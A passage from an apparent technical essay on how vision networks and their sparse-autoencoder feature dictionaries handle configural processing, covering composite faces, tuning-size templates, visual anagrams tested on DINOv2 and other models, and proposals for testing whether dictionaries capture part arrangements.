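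A simpler explanation is that VGG-Face responds in much the same way to everything unfamiliar, with no special mechanism for objects. Its internal layers were trained only on faces, so cups were as unfamiliar as upside-down faces. Its response patterns for different cups correlated at 0.94 with one another, and those for different upside-down faces at 0.84, compared with 0.27 for upright faces. As with Yin's volunteers, it is also unclear from the effect whether inversion disrupts the parts or their arrangement.

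Covering parts of the face seems more direct. In *Understanding of facial features in face perception* (2024), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested a face-trained network that was 86.5 per cent accurate on intact faces. Covering the eyebrows lowered accuracy by 43.0 percentage points on average, the eyes by 30.1, the mouth by 20.3 and the nose by 14.5. They also covered parts in combination and reported a synergy between them, which they took as evidence of holistic processing. But percentage accuracy is a poor scale for such a claim. The four losses add up to 107.9 points, which exceeds the network's original 86.5, so the effects of covering all four parts could not have been additive whatever the network computed.

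### Composite faces and widened noses

Recent studies have come closer to the stricter human tests. Akbari and Dobs (2025), in *Distinct Computational Mechanisms Underlie Holistic Processing of Faces and Non-Face Line Patterns*, gave composite faces to three networks based on VGG-16, one trained on 423 kinds of object, one trained on the faces of 1,714 people and one untrained. They compared each layer's activations for pairs of composites and counted a composite effect if the activations were less similar for aligned pairs than for misaligned pairs. For faces, only the face-trained network showed the effect. It was strongest in the later layers, and inverting the faces disrupted it.

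Akbari and Dobs also tested abstract line patterns, which produced about as large a composite effect as faces did in 29 human volunteers. Both trained networks showed an effect for these patterns, in earlier layers than for faces and whether the patterns were upright or upside down. A composite effect can therefore come from at least two processes in the same network, only one of which depends on orientation.

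Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Face-like holistic Processing in Non-Face Stimuli*, trained networks on a task that requires combining two distances. Each picture contained symbols in a pentagon, and the network had to sort the pictures into two groups. Group 1 contained pictures with a long first distance and a wide second one, and pictures with a short first distance and a narrow second one. Group 2 contained the other two combinations. If the correct output is 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 2, its interaction contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, so no sum of separate contributions from the two distances can produce it.

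In the control task, every picture in group 1 contained both © and ±, every picture in group 2 contained both ♡ and ≈, and each picture also had one symbol from the other group's pair. Zeng and colleagues designed this task so that a network would have to recognise at least two symbols, but a network can solve it by adding up a score for each symbol. If © and ± score +1 each and ♡ and ≈ score −1 each, every picture in group 1 totals +1 and every picture in group 2 totals −1.

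Networks trained on the distances did worse when the patterns were inverted, misaligned, reduced to a part or made into composites. Networks trained on the symbols were less affected by inversion and misalignment, and did better than before on parts and composites. These results suggest a link between configural tasks and holistic effects, but the composite result is weaker evidence for it. In the usual composite face, the half to be judged stays intact. Zeng and colleagues instead replaced one symbol and randomised its position, which destroyed one of the distances used in the task, so any network that relied on the distances would have done worse.

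Training on ordinary pictures seems to produce less sensitivity to arrangement. In *MINDSET*, Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) ran nine psychological experiments on 15 image networks, including several recent architectures. People notice a change in the relation between an object's parts more readily than a shift that preserves the relation, but the networks did not show this pattern. The MINDSET toolbox also contains Thatcher faces, but the nine experiments did not use them.

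The most detailed evidence about mechanism comes from vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and use attention to pass information between them. In *Leveraging Vision Transformers to Propose a Context-Dependent Computational Mechanism*, Saha, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) widened the noses in pictures of nine people in five steps, keeping every change within a single patch. By the third step, a face-trained transformer misidentified nearly all the pictures. Equally large changes made with noise or scrambled pixels in the same patch had much less effect.

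Saha and colleagues then restored the original nose patch at every stage of processing, but left the other patches as the wide nose had altered them. The network's confidence should have recovered if the nose patch itself were responsible for the mistaken identity, but the area under the confidence curve, which is smaller when confidence is lower, rose only from 1.60 to 1.81, compared with about 3.4 for noisy and scrambled noses. Most of the nose's influence therefore came through the other patches.

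Saha and colleagues interpret this as a change in how the eyes and mouth "look" to the network. But attention may have copied information about the nose to neighbouring positions without changing the description of the eyes. The activation at the eyes would then be the sum of eye and nose information, which an SAE could represent with an "eyes" latent and a "wide nose" latent. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

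In a follow-up, *Holistic Face Processing Emerges Through Contextual Part Enrichment in Face-Trained Vision Transformers* (2026), Saha, Konkle and Alvarez found that the influence through other patches fell sharply when faces were upside down and that object-trained models didn't show it. They left the composite and Thatcher tests for later work. In *When Models See Wholes* (2026), Doshi, Fel and colleagues found that a similar exchange between patches was essential in networks that can recognise objects from the arrangement of their patches.

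### Tuning size

A much simpler model produces the composite, inversion and part-whole effects without attention. Tan and Poggio (2016), in *Neural Tuning Size in a Model of Primate Visual Processing*, used HMAX, a model of the visual cortex with four layers:

1. S1 units detect edges in four orientations at every position and at several scales.
2. Each C1 unit takes the strongest response from a neighbourhood of S1 units, so small shifts of the picture matter less.
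3. S2 units compare regions of the C1 layer with stored templates. The templates are snapshots of C1 activity from random places in training faces, and storing them is all the learning there is.
4. Each C2 unit takes the best match for one template anywhere in the picture and at any scale.

The output is 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each template. Tan and Poggio define tuning size as how much of the face a template covers. At the scale they used, a whole face occupies 17 × 22 positions in the C1 layer. They cut the medium and small templates from the centres of the large ones and kept the rest of the model unchanged.

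| | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template, in C1 positions | 12 × 12 | 8 × 8 | 4 × 4 |
| Share of the face | 39% | 17% | 4% |
| Composite effect | Yes | Not reported | No |
| Inversion effect | Largest | Intermediate | Smallest |
| Part-whole effect | Larger | Not reported | Smaller |

A large template covers several parts of the face, while a small one covers roughly an eye or a nose. For the composite test, Tan and Poggio dimmed the bottom halves to a tenth of their brightness, to imitate a person attending to the top. The model's response counted as "same" if the two lists of 1,000 numbers were closer together than a threshold, which they set to give the correct answer on about 75 per cent of aligned trials with identical tops. With large templates, the model was more accurate when the halves were misaligned, as people are. With small templates, alignment made no difference.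 Because the same threshold applied to aligned and misaligned faces, the effect cannot be explained by a shift in readiness to answer "same", which is the main worry about the standard human design.

The matching rule explains why size matters. If x is the pattern of C1 activity in some region and t is the template, an S2 unit's response is a Gaussian function of the distance between them, which in its usual form is

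r = exp(−‖x − t‖² / 2σ²), with σ = 1/3.

The squared distance is a sum over positions. For a template that covers both sides of the join in a composite face, it is therefore the mismatch in the top half plus the mismatch in the bottom half. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

r = r_top × r_bottom.

Suppose two composites share a top half that fits the template at 0.9, while their bottom halves fit at 0.8 and 0.3. When the halves are aligned, the responses are 0.72 and 0.27, so the unit responds quite differently to two faces with the same top. Misalignment moves both bottom halves out of the position the template requires. If both then fit at 0.2, both responses are 0.18 and the difference disappears. A small template of an eye responds at 0.9 to all four pictures. A small template of a mouth responds differently to the two bottom halves, but it responds to the mouth wherever it is,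 so the difference is about the same whether or not the halves are aligned.

The product also accounts for the part-whole effect. Suppose two pairs of eyes fit a large template at 0.9 and 0.4. In a face whose other parts fit at 0.9, the responses are 0.81 and 0.36, a difference of 0.45. If the eyes appear alone and the empty surroundings fit at only 0.1, the responses are 0.09 and 0.04, a difference of only 0.05. In *Neural tuning size is a key factor underlying holistic face processing*, Tan and Poggio (2014) explain the inversion effect similarly: turning a face over changes the arrangement of its parts, and large templates are more sensitive to the arrangement of several parts.

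Two of the results count against common definitions of holistic processing. The small templates together covered the face about 43 times over but produced no composite effect, so processing every part is not enough to produce it. A single large template did produce the effect, although it covered less than half of the face, so a template of the whole face isn't necessary.

Tan and Poggio call the model a proof of principle, and some evidence counts against it as an account of people. In the model, different measures of holistic processing have the same cause, so they should correlate, but Leong and colleagues found almost no correlation between composite and inversion scores. A related model also gave a different result. *A specialized face-processing model inspired by the organization of monkey face patches* (Farzmahdi, Rajaei and colleagues, 2016) adds two layers to HMAX, one selective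 for viewpoint and one for identity. Its preprint, *A specialized face-processing network* (2015), reports a composite effect in the identity layer but no clear difference between aligned and misaligned faces in C2. Farzmahdi and colleagues mixed templates of four sizes, and the smaller ones may have diluted the effect in C2.

### Is a template configural?

Tan and Poggio's model is evidence against treating a holistic effect as proof that feature dictionaries fail. Its output is a list of separate units, and one of them is enough to produce a composite effect. No unit computes a relation between separate representations of the eyes and nose. A dictionary with one latent for each large template could therefore reproduce the effect completely.

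One could reply that matching a template is itself a configural computation, because a template fixes where the eyes are in relation to the nose. Tan and Poggio point out that moving the eyes apart would reduce the template's response. Some psychologists define holistic processing as this kind of matching. *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces* describes one such view, in which a template merges the parts and their configuration into a single object.

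A numerical example supports the reply. Suppose that each half of a face fits a template at 1 if it is the right half and at 0.4 if it is the wrong one, and that the response is the product of the two fits. The response is then 1 with both halves right, 0.4 with one right and 0.16 with neither, so the interaction contrast is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.36. Because the contrast is not zero, the response is not a sum of separate contributions from the two halves, which makes it configural in the sense used here. The contrast would be zero on a logarithmic scale, but later layers receive the response and not its logarithm.

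The reply is right about what a template computes, but a template still doesn't represent the relation. A response of 0.4 could mean that the top half is wrong, that the bottom half is wrong or that the spacing is slightly off, and a researcher couldn't tell which from the number alone. The unit also can't apply the same arrangement to new parts, as a detector for "duck on top" must. A large set of overlapping templates might contain this information collectively, but a researcher would have to extract it from the whole set. A dictionary of such latents would therefore contain the outcome, which is the first of the three questions asked of every dictionary, but it wouldn't show the constituents and their relation, which is the second.

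Partial templates do avoid one weakness of whole-face templates, which are needed in huge numbers. Tan and Poggio took their 1,000 templates from 50 faces and ran the tests on different faces. A dictionary of moderate size could therefore show holistic effects even for people not in its training data.

### Sparse autoencoders on face recognition networks

Researchers have begun to train SAEs on face recognition systems, the kind of network these tests were made for. A face recognition system turns a photograph into a list of numbers, often 512, and accepts two photographs as the same person if their lists are similar enough. Engineers call the list a template, but "identity vector" is clearer because the list is unrelated to Tan and Poggio's stored patterns. In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on the identity vectors of four systems. On average,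 32 latents were active for each face.

To find a latent for a concept such as "bald", they used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. They picked the 1,024 photographs that matched "bald" best and the 1,024 that matched it worst, and looked for latents that were active much more often on the first set than on the second. They kept a latent only if CLIP matched its label to at least 80 per cent of the 10,000 photographs that activated it most. They found latents for baldness, smiling, eyeglasses and East Asian appearance, among other things.

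Todorov and colleagues then edited faces by adding a multiple α of the latent's dictionary vector d, scaled to length 1, to the identity vector x:

x′ = (x + αd) / ‖x + αd‖

The division restores the vector to length 1. To check an edit, they used a separate network to turn x′ back into a picture, then scored the picture with phrases that had not been used to choose the latent. At α = 0.4, the average score for baldness rose by 0.28 to 0.53, depending on the system. For one system, they repeated the check on four other concepts with a second picture generator, and the scores moved in the same direction.

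After the edits, the systems still matched nearly all pairs showing the same person. Todorov and colleagues set each system's threshold so that it wrongly accepted 1 per cent of pairs showing different people. Before editing, the systems wrongly rejected between 0.20 and 0.33 per cent of matching pairs. The researchers then tested every latent in turn at α = 1, where the added vector is as long as the identity vector. The most damaging latent raised the false rejection rate to at most 0.73 per cent.

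The latents still may not capture what makes a face recognisable. The rebuilt vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.77 to 0.83 with the originals, which leaves at least 31 to 41 per cent of their squared length unexplained. An edit adds d to the original vector rather than the reconstruction, so whatever the dictionary misses stays in place and can still identify the person. The search also favours properties that people can name and that look much the same on any face. A fixed vector could plausibly represent a pair of glasses, but the way one person's eyes sit above their nose would be harder to represent, and few people would think to type it into CLIP.

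### A composite test for latents

No published study appears to have given SAE latents the composite or part-whole test, although the materials exist. A researcher could take two composite faces with the same top half and different bottom halves and record how much each latent's activation differs between them. The latent's composite score would be this difference when the halves are aligned minus the difference when they are misaligned, with upside-down faces as a control. Computing Akbari and Dobs's measure on both the original activations and the SAE's reconstructions would show whether the dictionary preserves the effect. If the effect appears in the original activations but not in the reconstructions, it depends on something in the reconstruction error. A latent that scores above zero may be working like a large template, but a latent that only adds up evidence from the two halves could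 also score above zero, because misalignment may weaken the evidence from the bottom half. The researcher should therefore also show the network each half alone and a blank picture, and compute the interaction contrast.

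## Object pictures made from the same patches, and the dictionaries of vision models

Composite faces only suit networks that recognise faces, but most of the vision models with large feature dictionaries recognise objects of all kinds. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether such models use the arrangement of an image's parts. Each item is a pair of pictures made from the same 16 square patches, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A model that uses only the contents of the patches cannot tell the two pictures apart.

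In a simpler test in 2022, Baker and Elder cut silhouettes along the horizontal midline, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the halves, which kept the local outline but broke up the overall shape. Doshi and colleagues object that flipping has no effect on a symmetrical shape, and that black-and-white silhouettes can hide subtle differences in configuration. Their own pictures avoid both problems because the rearranged version is a second object with its own correct answer.

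### Making and scoring an anagram

Doshi and colleagues made the pictures with DeepFloyd IF, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step. At every step they obtained two predictions of the noise. For the first, the generator treated the unfinished picture as a painting of a wolf. For the second, they shuffled the 16 squares and the generator treated the result as a painting of an elephant. They then put the second prediction back in the original order and added the two:

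ε = ε_wolf + unshuffle(ε_elephant)

Removing this combined noise makes the picture look more like a wolf in one arrangement and more like an elephant in the other. Every prompt asked for black paint on a grey background, so colour and texture are weak clues to which animal the picture shows. It helps to call the 16 large squares "pieces" to avoid confusing them with a vision transformer's own patches, which are much smaller.

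There are nine categories (bear, rabbit, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf) and 72 pairs. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly:

Configural Shape Score = pairs with both pictures correct / all pairs

A model that guesses at random names one picture in nine correctly on average. If its two guesses are independent, it gets both pictures in a pair right with probability 1/81, or 1.2 per cent, which is less than one pair out of 72. A model that ignores arrangement never gets both right, because it gives the same answer to both pictures and the correct answers differ. It therefore scores zero, even if it names half of all the pictures correctly.

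### Solving anagrams without relating the pieces

A model might still solve the anagrams with small detectors, because rearranging the pieces creates new joins, and an ear or a paw might appear at one of them. Doshi and colleagues tested this with BagNets, networks whose units each take input from a square at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The three BagNets recognised 41, 55 and 61 per cent of photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, but solved only 2, 1 and 4 of the 72 pairs.

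This result also helps address a flaw in the procedure. The pictures are 256 pixels wide, but the models receive only the central 224, so each picture loses a 16-pixel strip along every edge. A piece in the middle of one picture and at the edge of the other loses a quarter of its area in the second, and a corner piece loses 44 per cent. The two inputs therefore don't contain exactly the same patches. But if models could use the missing strips to find the answer, BagNets should have benefited as well.

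BagNets can't rule out a different shortcut, in which a model adds up evidence from each piece and that evidence depends on the piece's position. Suppose a picture has only two pieces, p and q, and the model answers "wolf" if the total is positive and "elephant" if it is negative. Piece p contributes +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and piece q contributes the reverse.

| Arrangement | Left piece | Right piece | Total | Answer |
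|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, then q | +1 | +1 | +2 | Wolf |
| q, then p | −1 | −1 | −2 | Elephant |

The model solves the pair even though p's contribution never depends on q. Objects in photographs can be almost anywhere, so training does little to favor such a rule. But each anagram shows one clearly visible animal, and a crude version of the rule could work on some of them. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model is sensitive to arrangement, but weaker evidence that it relates the pieces to one another.

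### Results for 86 models

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. The five in this table cover most of the range.

| Model | Trained on | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Configural Shape Score (%) | Pairs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Pictures with text | 74.96 | 77.78 | 56 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Pictures without labels | 84.1 | 61.11 | 44 |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled pictures | 76.35 | 23.61 | 17 |
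| ResNet-50 | Labelled pictures | Not reported | 16.67 | 12 |
| BagNet-33 | Labelled pictures | 61.28 | 5.5 | 4 |

ViT-B/16 is a medium-sized vision transformer with patches 16 pixels wide. The SigLIP model has the same basic design and about the same ImageNet accuracy, but it solved more than three times as many pairs. The architecture can't explain the gap, so the training probably does. The models differed in both training pictures and training method, and it isn't clear which mattered.

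The models were also scored differently. For most models, Doshi and colleagues took the scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and grouped the relevant ones into the nine categories. For SigLIP, they compared each picture with written descriptions of the categories, which may have been easier. The difference in scoring can't explain the whole pattern, because DINOv2 used an ordinary ImageNet classifier and still solved 44 pairs. The best models came close to human volunteers, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second.

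An older measure, shape bias, ranks the models differently. It measures how often a model goes by shape when a picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Across the 86 models, shape bias and the Configural Shape Score correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41 per cent of the variance in the other (0.64²).

A model can increase its shape bias without improving its Configural Shape Score, just by getting worse at texture. Doshi and colleagues tested three methods that increase shape bias: training on pictures with altered textures, training on pictures designed to fool the model, and passing on only the most active units in each layer. All three left the Configural Shape Score roughly unchanged. Shape bias also rose when they erased the misleading texture from the background of the test pictures, even though this did not change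 the model.

### Where patches exchange information

Patches in a vision transformer can exchange information only through attention, so blocking attention should show where the model combines them. Doshi and colleagues blocked attention in DINOv2-B/14 in four steps.

1. The model divides a picture into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. Each patch is 14 pixels wide, so an anagram piece is between four and five patches across.
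2. In one attention layer at a time, they allowed each patch to attend only to patches within one or two steps of it, counting steps horizontally and vertically. In the opposite condition, they blocked those nearby patches and left all the others available.
3. In both conditions they left the class token alone. This is an extra token that gathers information about the whole picture for classification.
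4. They compared the class token with its normal value and scored the anagrams again.

Letting patches attend only to their neighbours changed the class token and lowered the anagram score substantially. The effect was largest in the middle layers and much smaller in early and late layers. Blocking attention to neighbours had little or no effect in any layer. ViT-B/16, which had solved only 17 pairs before attention was restricted, depended less on distant patches.

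This counts against the idea that DINOv2 takes the shortcut of adding up evidence from each patch and its position. If it did, information would not have to be exchanged between patches, because the class token could collect the evidence from every position by itself. The model apparently adjusts its representation of each patch based on distant patches, mostly in the middle layers.

Doshi and colleagues go further and conclude that attention beyond two patches is necessary and sufficient. But their two conditions remove very different amounts of information. Only 13 of the 256 patches lie within two steps of a given patch, counting the patch itself. Restricting attention to these patches therefore blocks about 95 per cent of the picture, while excluding them blocks about 5 per cent. Letting each patch attend to only 13 distant patches, instead of 13 near ones, would show whether distance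 matters or only the number of patches. The experiment also doesn't show which features lead one patch to attend to another, which depends on how attention compares the features at two positions.

In a second analysis, Doshi and colleagues compared pairs of pictures in which the same pieces formed different animals, different pieces formed different animals, or different pieces formed the same animal. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, which solved as many anagrams as SigLIP, activations were most similar for pictures with the same pieces. Just past the middle of the network, activations for pictures of the same animal began to grow more similar, and by the final layers it made no difference whether two pictures shared their pieces. In ResNet-50, activations remained most similar for pictures with the same pieces through the last layer.

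This makes the last layer an easy case for a feature dictionary. An "elephant" latent and a "wolf" latent there would be enough to tell the two pictures apart, but neither would reveal anything about how the model had combined the pieces.

### A dictionary of DINOv2

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published analysis of this kind, and it studies almost the same model, a version of DINOv2-B with four registers, which are extra tokens not tied to any place in the picture. Fel and colleagues trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on this model. About eight latents are active on each token, and the reconstruction explains more than 88 per cent of the variance. SAEs often learn different latents each time they are trained, so Fel and colleagues required every dictionary vector to be a weighted average of real activations to make the dictionary more stable.

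The researchers then looked at which latents matter for each task. A linear classifier with weights w computes w · x, so if x is a sum of dictionary vectors, each latent's average contribution is its mean activation times dᵢ · w. Object classification used a wide range of latents. For segmentation, in which a model labels every region of a picture, the 50 most important latents all marked the borders of objects. The cues for depth estimation were converging lines, shadows, and changes between fine and coarse texture. Hundreds of latents were active only on the registers, and those the researchers examined tracked properties of the whole scene, such as lighting or motion blur.

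Some of the most important latents for classification, which Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" latents, seem configural. One of them is active all over a picture of a rabbit except on the rabbit, and it switches off everywhere if the researchers remove the rabbit. Its activity on a patch of grass therefore depends on another part of the picture. A heatmap of this latent would misleadingly suggest that the model was relying on the background.

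An Elsewhere latent doesn't require an interaction, however. Let "present" be 1 on every patch if there is a rabbit anywhere in the picture, and let "here" be 1 only on the rabbit itself. The formula

elsewhere = present − here

gives 0 − 0 = 0 without a rabbit, 1 − 0 = 1 on the grass around one, and 1 − 1 = 0 on the rabbit. Attention has to carry the news of the rabbit across the picture, but after that subtraction is enough. The latent is good evidence that a dictionary can contain the result of a long-range exchange. It doesn't show that a dictionary can represent how parts are arranged.

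Comparing models could help to find latents that encode arrangement. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one set of 6,144 latents to describe DINOv2, SigLIP and an ImageNet-trained ViT together, the same three families that differ so much on the anagrams. Latents that encode arrangement might be active in DINOv2 and SigLIP but rarely in the ViT. They found a large group of latents that favour two of the three models, but they didn't report which two or test the latents on rearranged pictures. They also found latents for converging lines, tilted views and the corners of boxes that were active only in DINOv2. Corners and vanishing points depend on how lines are arranged, so these latents would be good candidates for further tests.

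### Signs of a different geometry

Fel and colleagues found several departures from the idea that activations are sums of a few nearly perpendicular directions. On that view, most latents should be inactive on most tokens, and dictionary vectors should overlap very little. But three latents were active across the entire dataset, and they indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. The dictionary vectors also overlapped more than random vectors would, and some pairs pointed in nearly opposite directions and had opposite meanings, such as white shirts and black shirts.

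The way the model represents position also changes from layer to layer. A linear decoder could recover a patch's exact position up to layer 8 of 12, after which its accuracy collapsed. By the end, positional information occupied only two dimensions. This fits the masking experiment, since a model needs precise positions while it is putting pieces together and can discard them afterwards. However, nobody has tested whether the two findings are connected.

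Within a single picture, the patches' activations lie close to a smooth, low-dimensional surface, so one can move from one patch's activation to another's through many intermediate ones. Fel and colleagues call this local connectedness. The smoothness remained after they removed the information about position, so it does not come only from neighbouring patches having similar positions.

To account for these findings, they propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis. A patch on a rabbit, for instance, might be mostly "rabbit" among animals, mostly "brown" among colours and mostly "fluffy" among textures. The hypothesis is that each group contains a few landmark vectors, or archetypes, and that an activation is a sum of mixtures, one from each active group:

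x = Σ_g Σ_j z_gj a_gj, where z_gj ≥ 0 and Σ_j z_gj = 1 for every active group g

Here a_gj is archetype j of group g, and z_gj is its share of the mixture. The possible mixtures within a group fill a solid shape with the archetypes at its corners. The hypothesis is named after the Minkowski sum of these shapes, which is the set of all vectors made by adding one point from each shape.

Attention is the main theoretical reason to expect this. Each attention head outputs a mixture of vectors, meaning a weighted average with positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds these mixtures together.

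The empirical support is thinner, and Fel and colleagues describe it as preliminary. They found that a straight line between two activations soon leaves the region where real activations lie, while a path that steps through neighbouring activations stays close to it. The second path stays close partly by construction, since it consists of real activations. They also found that mixtures of only ten archetypes per picture could reconstruct patches as well as the SAE. But this comparison strongly favours the archetypes, because they are chosen to suit each picture, while the SAE uses one dictionary for every picture.

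If the hypothesis is right, a feature is a landmark one can only approach, rather than a direction one can follow indefinitely. This would change less about how configural computation is represented, because contributions from different groups still add. If A changes only the mixture of animals and B changes only the mixture of colours, the interaction contrast of x is zero, as it is for two separate latents in an SAE. For the model to represent that the duck is on top of the capybara, some group would still need an archetype for that relation.

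The hypothesis would also make dictionaries harder to learn. Fel and colleagues prove that activations alone generally don't determine the groups. For example, a regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of two triangles pointing in opposite directions, and also of three line segments. A researcher who saw activations fill a hexagon couldn't tell whether the model used two groups of three archetypes or three groups of two. Fel and colleagues recommend looking at attention weights and earlier layers to find out.

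### Local and whole-image latents

A latent labelled "dog" might respond to an entire dog or to a bit of fur, so the label doesn't show how much of the picture the latent depends on. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) tried to measure this dependence for SAEs trained on CLIP. They took two crops of the same picture, shifted by a single patch, so that most patches appeared in both but with slightly different surroundings and positions. For each latent, they mapped where it was active in the area shared by both crops and computed how far its activity moved between them, as a fraction of that area's diagonal. A latent's Contextual Dependency Score is the average of this fraction over the five pictures that activated it most. The score is 0 if the latent stays on the same ear in both crops, and close to 1 if it jumps from one corner of the shared area to the opposite corner.

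Most latents had low scores, but a smaller group scored much higher. In CLIP-B/16, this group contained 7,247 of the 24,576 latents. Ro and colleagues interpret these latents as carrying information about the whole image. They were active mainly on a few patches with unusually large activations. Earlier research had found that vision transformers tend to store information about the whole image in such patches, often in empty parts of the background.

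Ro and colleagues then removed each group in turn and trained linear classifiers on what was left. For CLIP-B/16, ImageNet accuracy was 74.8 per cent with the original activations, 75.5 without the whole-image latents and 64.9 without the local ones. The score for labelling the regions of a picture fell from 25.9 to 11.7 without the local latents and hardly changed without the whole-image ones. DINOv2 and SigLIP2 gave broadly similar results, but in the highest-resolution CLIP model, removing either group improved ImageNet accuracy.

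In these results, a latent counts as local if its activity stays on the same part of the scene when the crop shifts, regardless of how much of the picture it needs. A latent that is active on an elephant's patches only when the pieces of the elephant are in the right order would count as local, because its activity would stay on the elephant, even though it depends on the whole animal. The results therefore don't establish that vision models recognise objects from local details or that arrangement matters little.

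A researcher could use anagrams to separate the two by finding the same piece in both arrangements and comparing how active each latent is on it. A latent for fur should be about equally active in both, while the activity of a latent that depends on the surrounding animal should change.

### Interpreting the latents of vision models

A dictionary that preserves the effect of arrangement is still of limited use if nobody can tell what its latents mean. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained their attention on three kinds of SAE on DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT, and tested how well their latents could be explained. They divided pictures into a 4 × 4 grid and had one AI model describe each square separately. A language model was given the descriptions and a latent's activity on each square. It generated an explanation of the latent, then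 used it to predict the latent's activity on new pictures. The latent's autointerpretability score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

The SAEs explained between 89 and 99 per cent of the variance in the activations, but their average autointerpretability scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Other common measures of SAE quality didn't predict these scores and mostly didn't agree with one another. High reconstruction is easier to achieve when many latents are active, and in one of the three designs about half of all latents were active at a time. But the sparsest design, with under 1 per cent active, also explained at least 89 per cent of the variance, and its average score was no higher than 0.43.

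In a survey of 16 volunteers, the language model's scores correlated with the volunteers' scores at 0.62. This estimate is based on 14 pictures and two latents, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87.

For configural latents in particular, a low score may reflect a flaw in the test. The language model receives descriptions of 16 close-ups, but none of the whole picture. Anagrams also have a 4 × 4 grid, so the two pictures of a pair would produce much the same 16 descriptions in a different order. A latent that responded to the elephant and not to the wolf would be very hard to explain from those descriptions, even if a person looking at the pictures could tell at once what it responded to. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that captions discard visual information and suggest that newer models could process the pictures directly.

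### An anagram test for reconstructions

DINOv2 solves most of the anagrams and has a large dictionary, so the obvious experiment is to replace its activations with the SAE's reconstructions and score the anagrams again. No published study appears to have done this. Several studies have made similar replacements and tested them on other pictures, so the experiment is practical.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) replaced MLP layers in CLIP with transcoders whose latents can contribute to several later layers. The replacement largely preserved CLIP's accuracy on ordinary classification, especially when limited to the later layers. In one of the models, the transcoders explained at least 96 per cent of the variance in the first and last layers but only about 86 per cent around layers 7 to 9. *Metonymic Circuits for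 Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) replaced all 12 MLP layers of a CLIP model with ordinary transcoders and lowered its accuracy only from 74.3 to 72.9 per cent. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tested circuits of SAE latents in DINOv2, CLIP and a ViT on 1,500 ImageNet photographs.

Good results on photographs are weak evidence that a dictionary captures arrangement. BagNet-33 recognises 61 per cent of ImageNet photographs but solves only 4 anagrams, so a dictionary could lose much of a model's information about arrangement and still score reasonably well on ImageNet.

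The anagram test would need a control, because any damage to a model is likely to lower its score on pairs. A model that names each picture correctly with probability 0.9 gets both pictures of a pair right about 0.9² = 81 per cent of the time. If poor reconstruction lowers the probability to 0.8, the score falls to 64 per cent, even if the damage has nothing to do with arrangement. A suitable control would be ordinary paintings of the same nine animals, made with the same generator and prompts but without a second arrangement, then paired at random and scored in the same way. Paintings are a better control than photographs because an SAE trained on ImageNet may reconstruct all paintings badly.

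| Anagram pairs | Ordinary pairs | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Score holds | Score holds | The dictionary keeps what the model needs to solve anagrams |
| Score falls | Score holds | The dictionary loses information about arrangement |
| Score falls | Score falls equally | The reconstruction is poor in general |

The second result would count against the dictionary, and the model's mistakes could confirm this. If the reconstructions have lost the arrangement, the model should tend to give the same answer to both pictures of a pair, whereas general damage should produce more varied mistakes. The test would need more pictures, since a score of 44 out of 72 has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points.

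How strongly the first result would support the dictionary depends on the layer. In an early layer, the reconstructions need to preserve only the contents and positions of the patches, because later attention layers can still combine them. In the last layer, a latent for each animal is enough. Fel and colleagues' dictionary describes the last layer, so a good score there would be weak evidence. The classifier that Doshi and colleagues used for DINOv2 also appears to take input from the last four layers. If so, replacing only one of them would leave the original information available in the others. The middle layers would be the most informative to test, and Chatzoudis and colleagues' transcoders did worst there.

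Even a good score in the middle layers would show only that the dictionary contains the outcome. To see whether it also contains the constituents and their relation, a researcher would have to find the latents that differ between the two arrangements and test them on new animals. A latent that is active only for one particular elephant made of those 16 pieces is close to a template. A latent for "head to the left of the body" should also be active for a wolf or a turtle facing the same way, and should switch off when the researcher swaps the pieces containing the head and body.

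## How a network could encode a relation, and what a dictionary would find

A dictionary can contain a latent for "head to the left of the body" only if the network stores that relation as a direction, but the network may store it another way. Wattenberg and Viégas survey the codes theorists have proposed for relations and work out what an SAE would find if a network used them. They call these arguments conjectural, and many concern idealised networks. Researchers have since looked for several of the codes in trained models.

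Plain addition loses the order. If a duck is (1, 0) and a capybara is (0, 1), both scenes become (1, 1). In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn based a general case against neural networks on problems of this kind. Anyone who can understand "the duck is on the capybara" can also understand "the capybara is on the duck". They argued that this takes symbols arranged in a structure, which a network lacks unless it merely implements a symbolic system. Paul Smolensky replied in 1990 with tensor products, a scheme in which each role also has a vector, say (1, 0) for "on top" and (0, 1) for "underneath". The scheme multiplies every number in an animal's vector by every number in its role's vector, then adds the results for the two animals. A duck on a capybara becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and a capybara on a duck becomes (0, 1, 1, 0), so simple linear algebra can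 recover which animal has which role.

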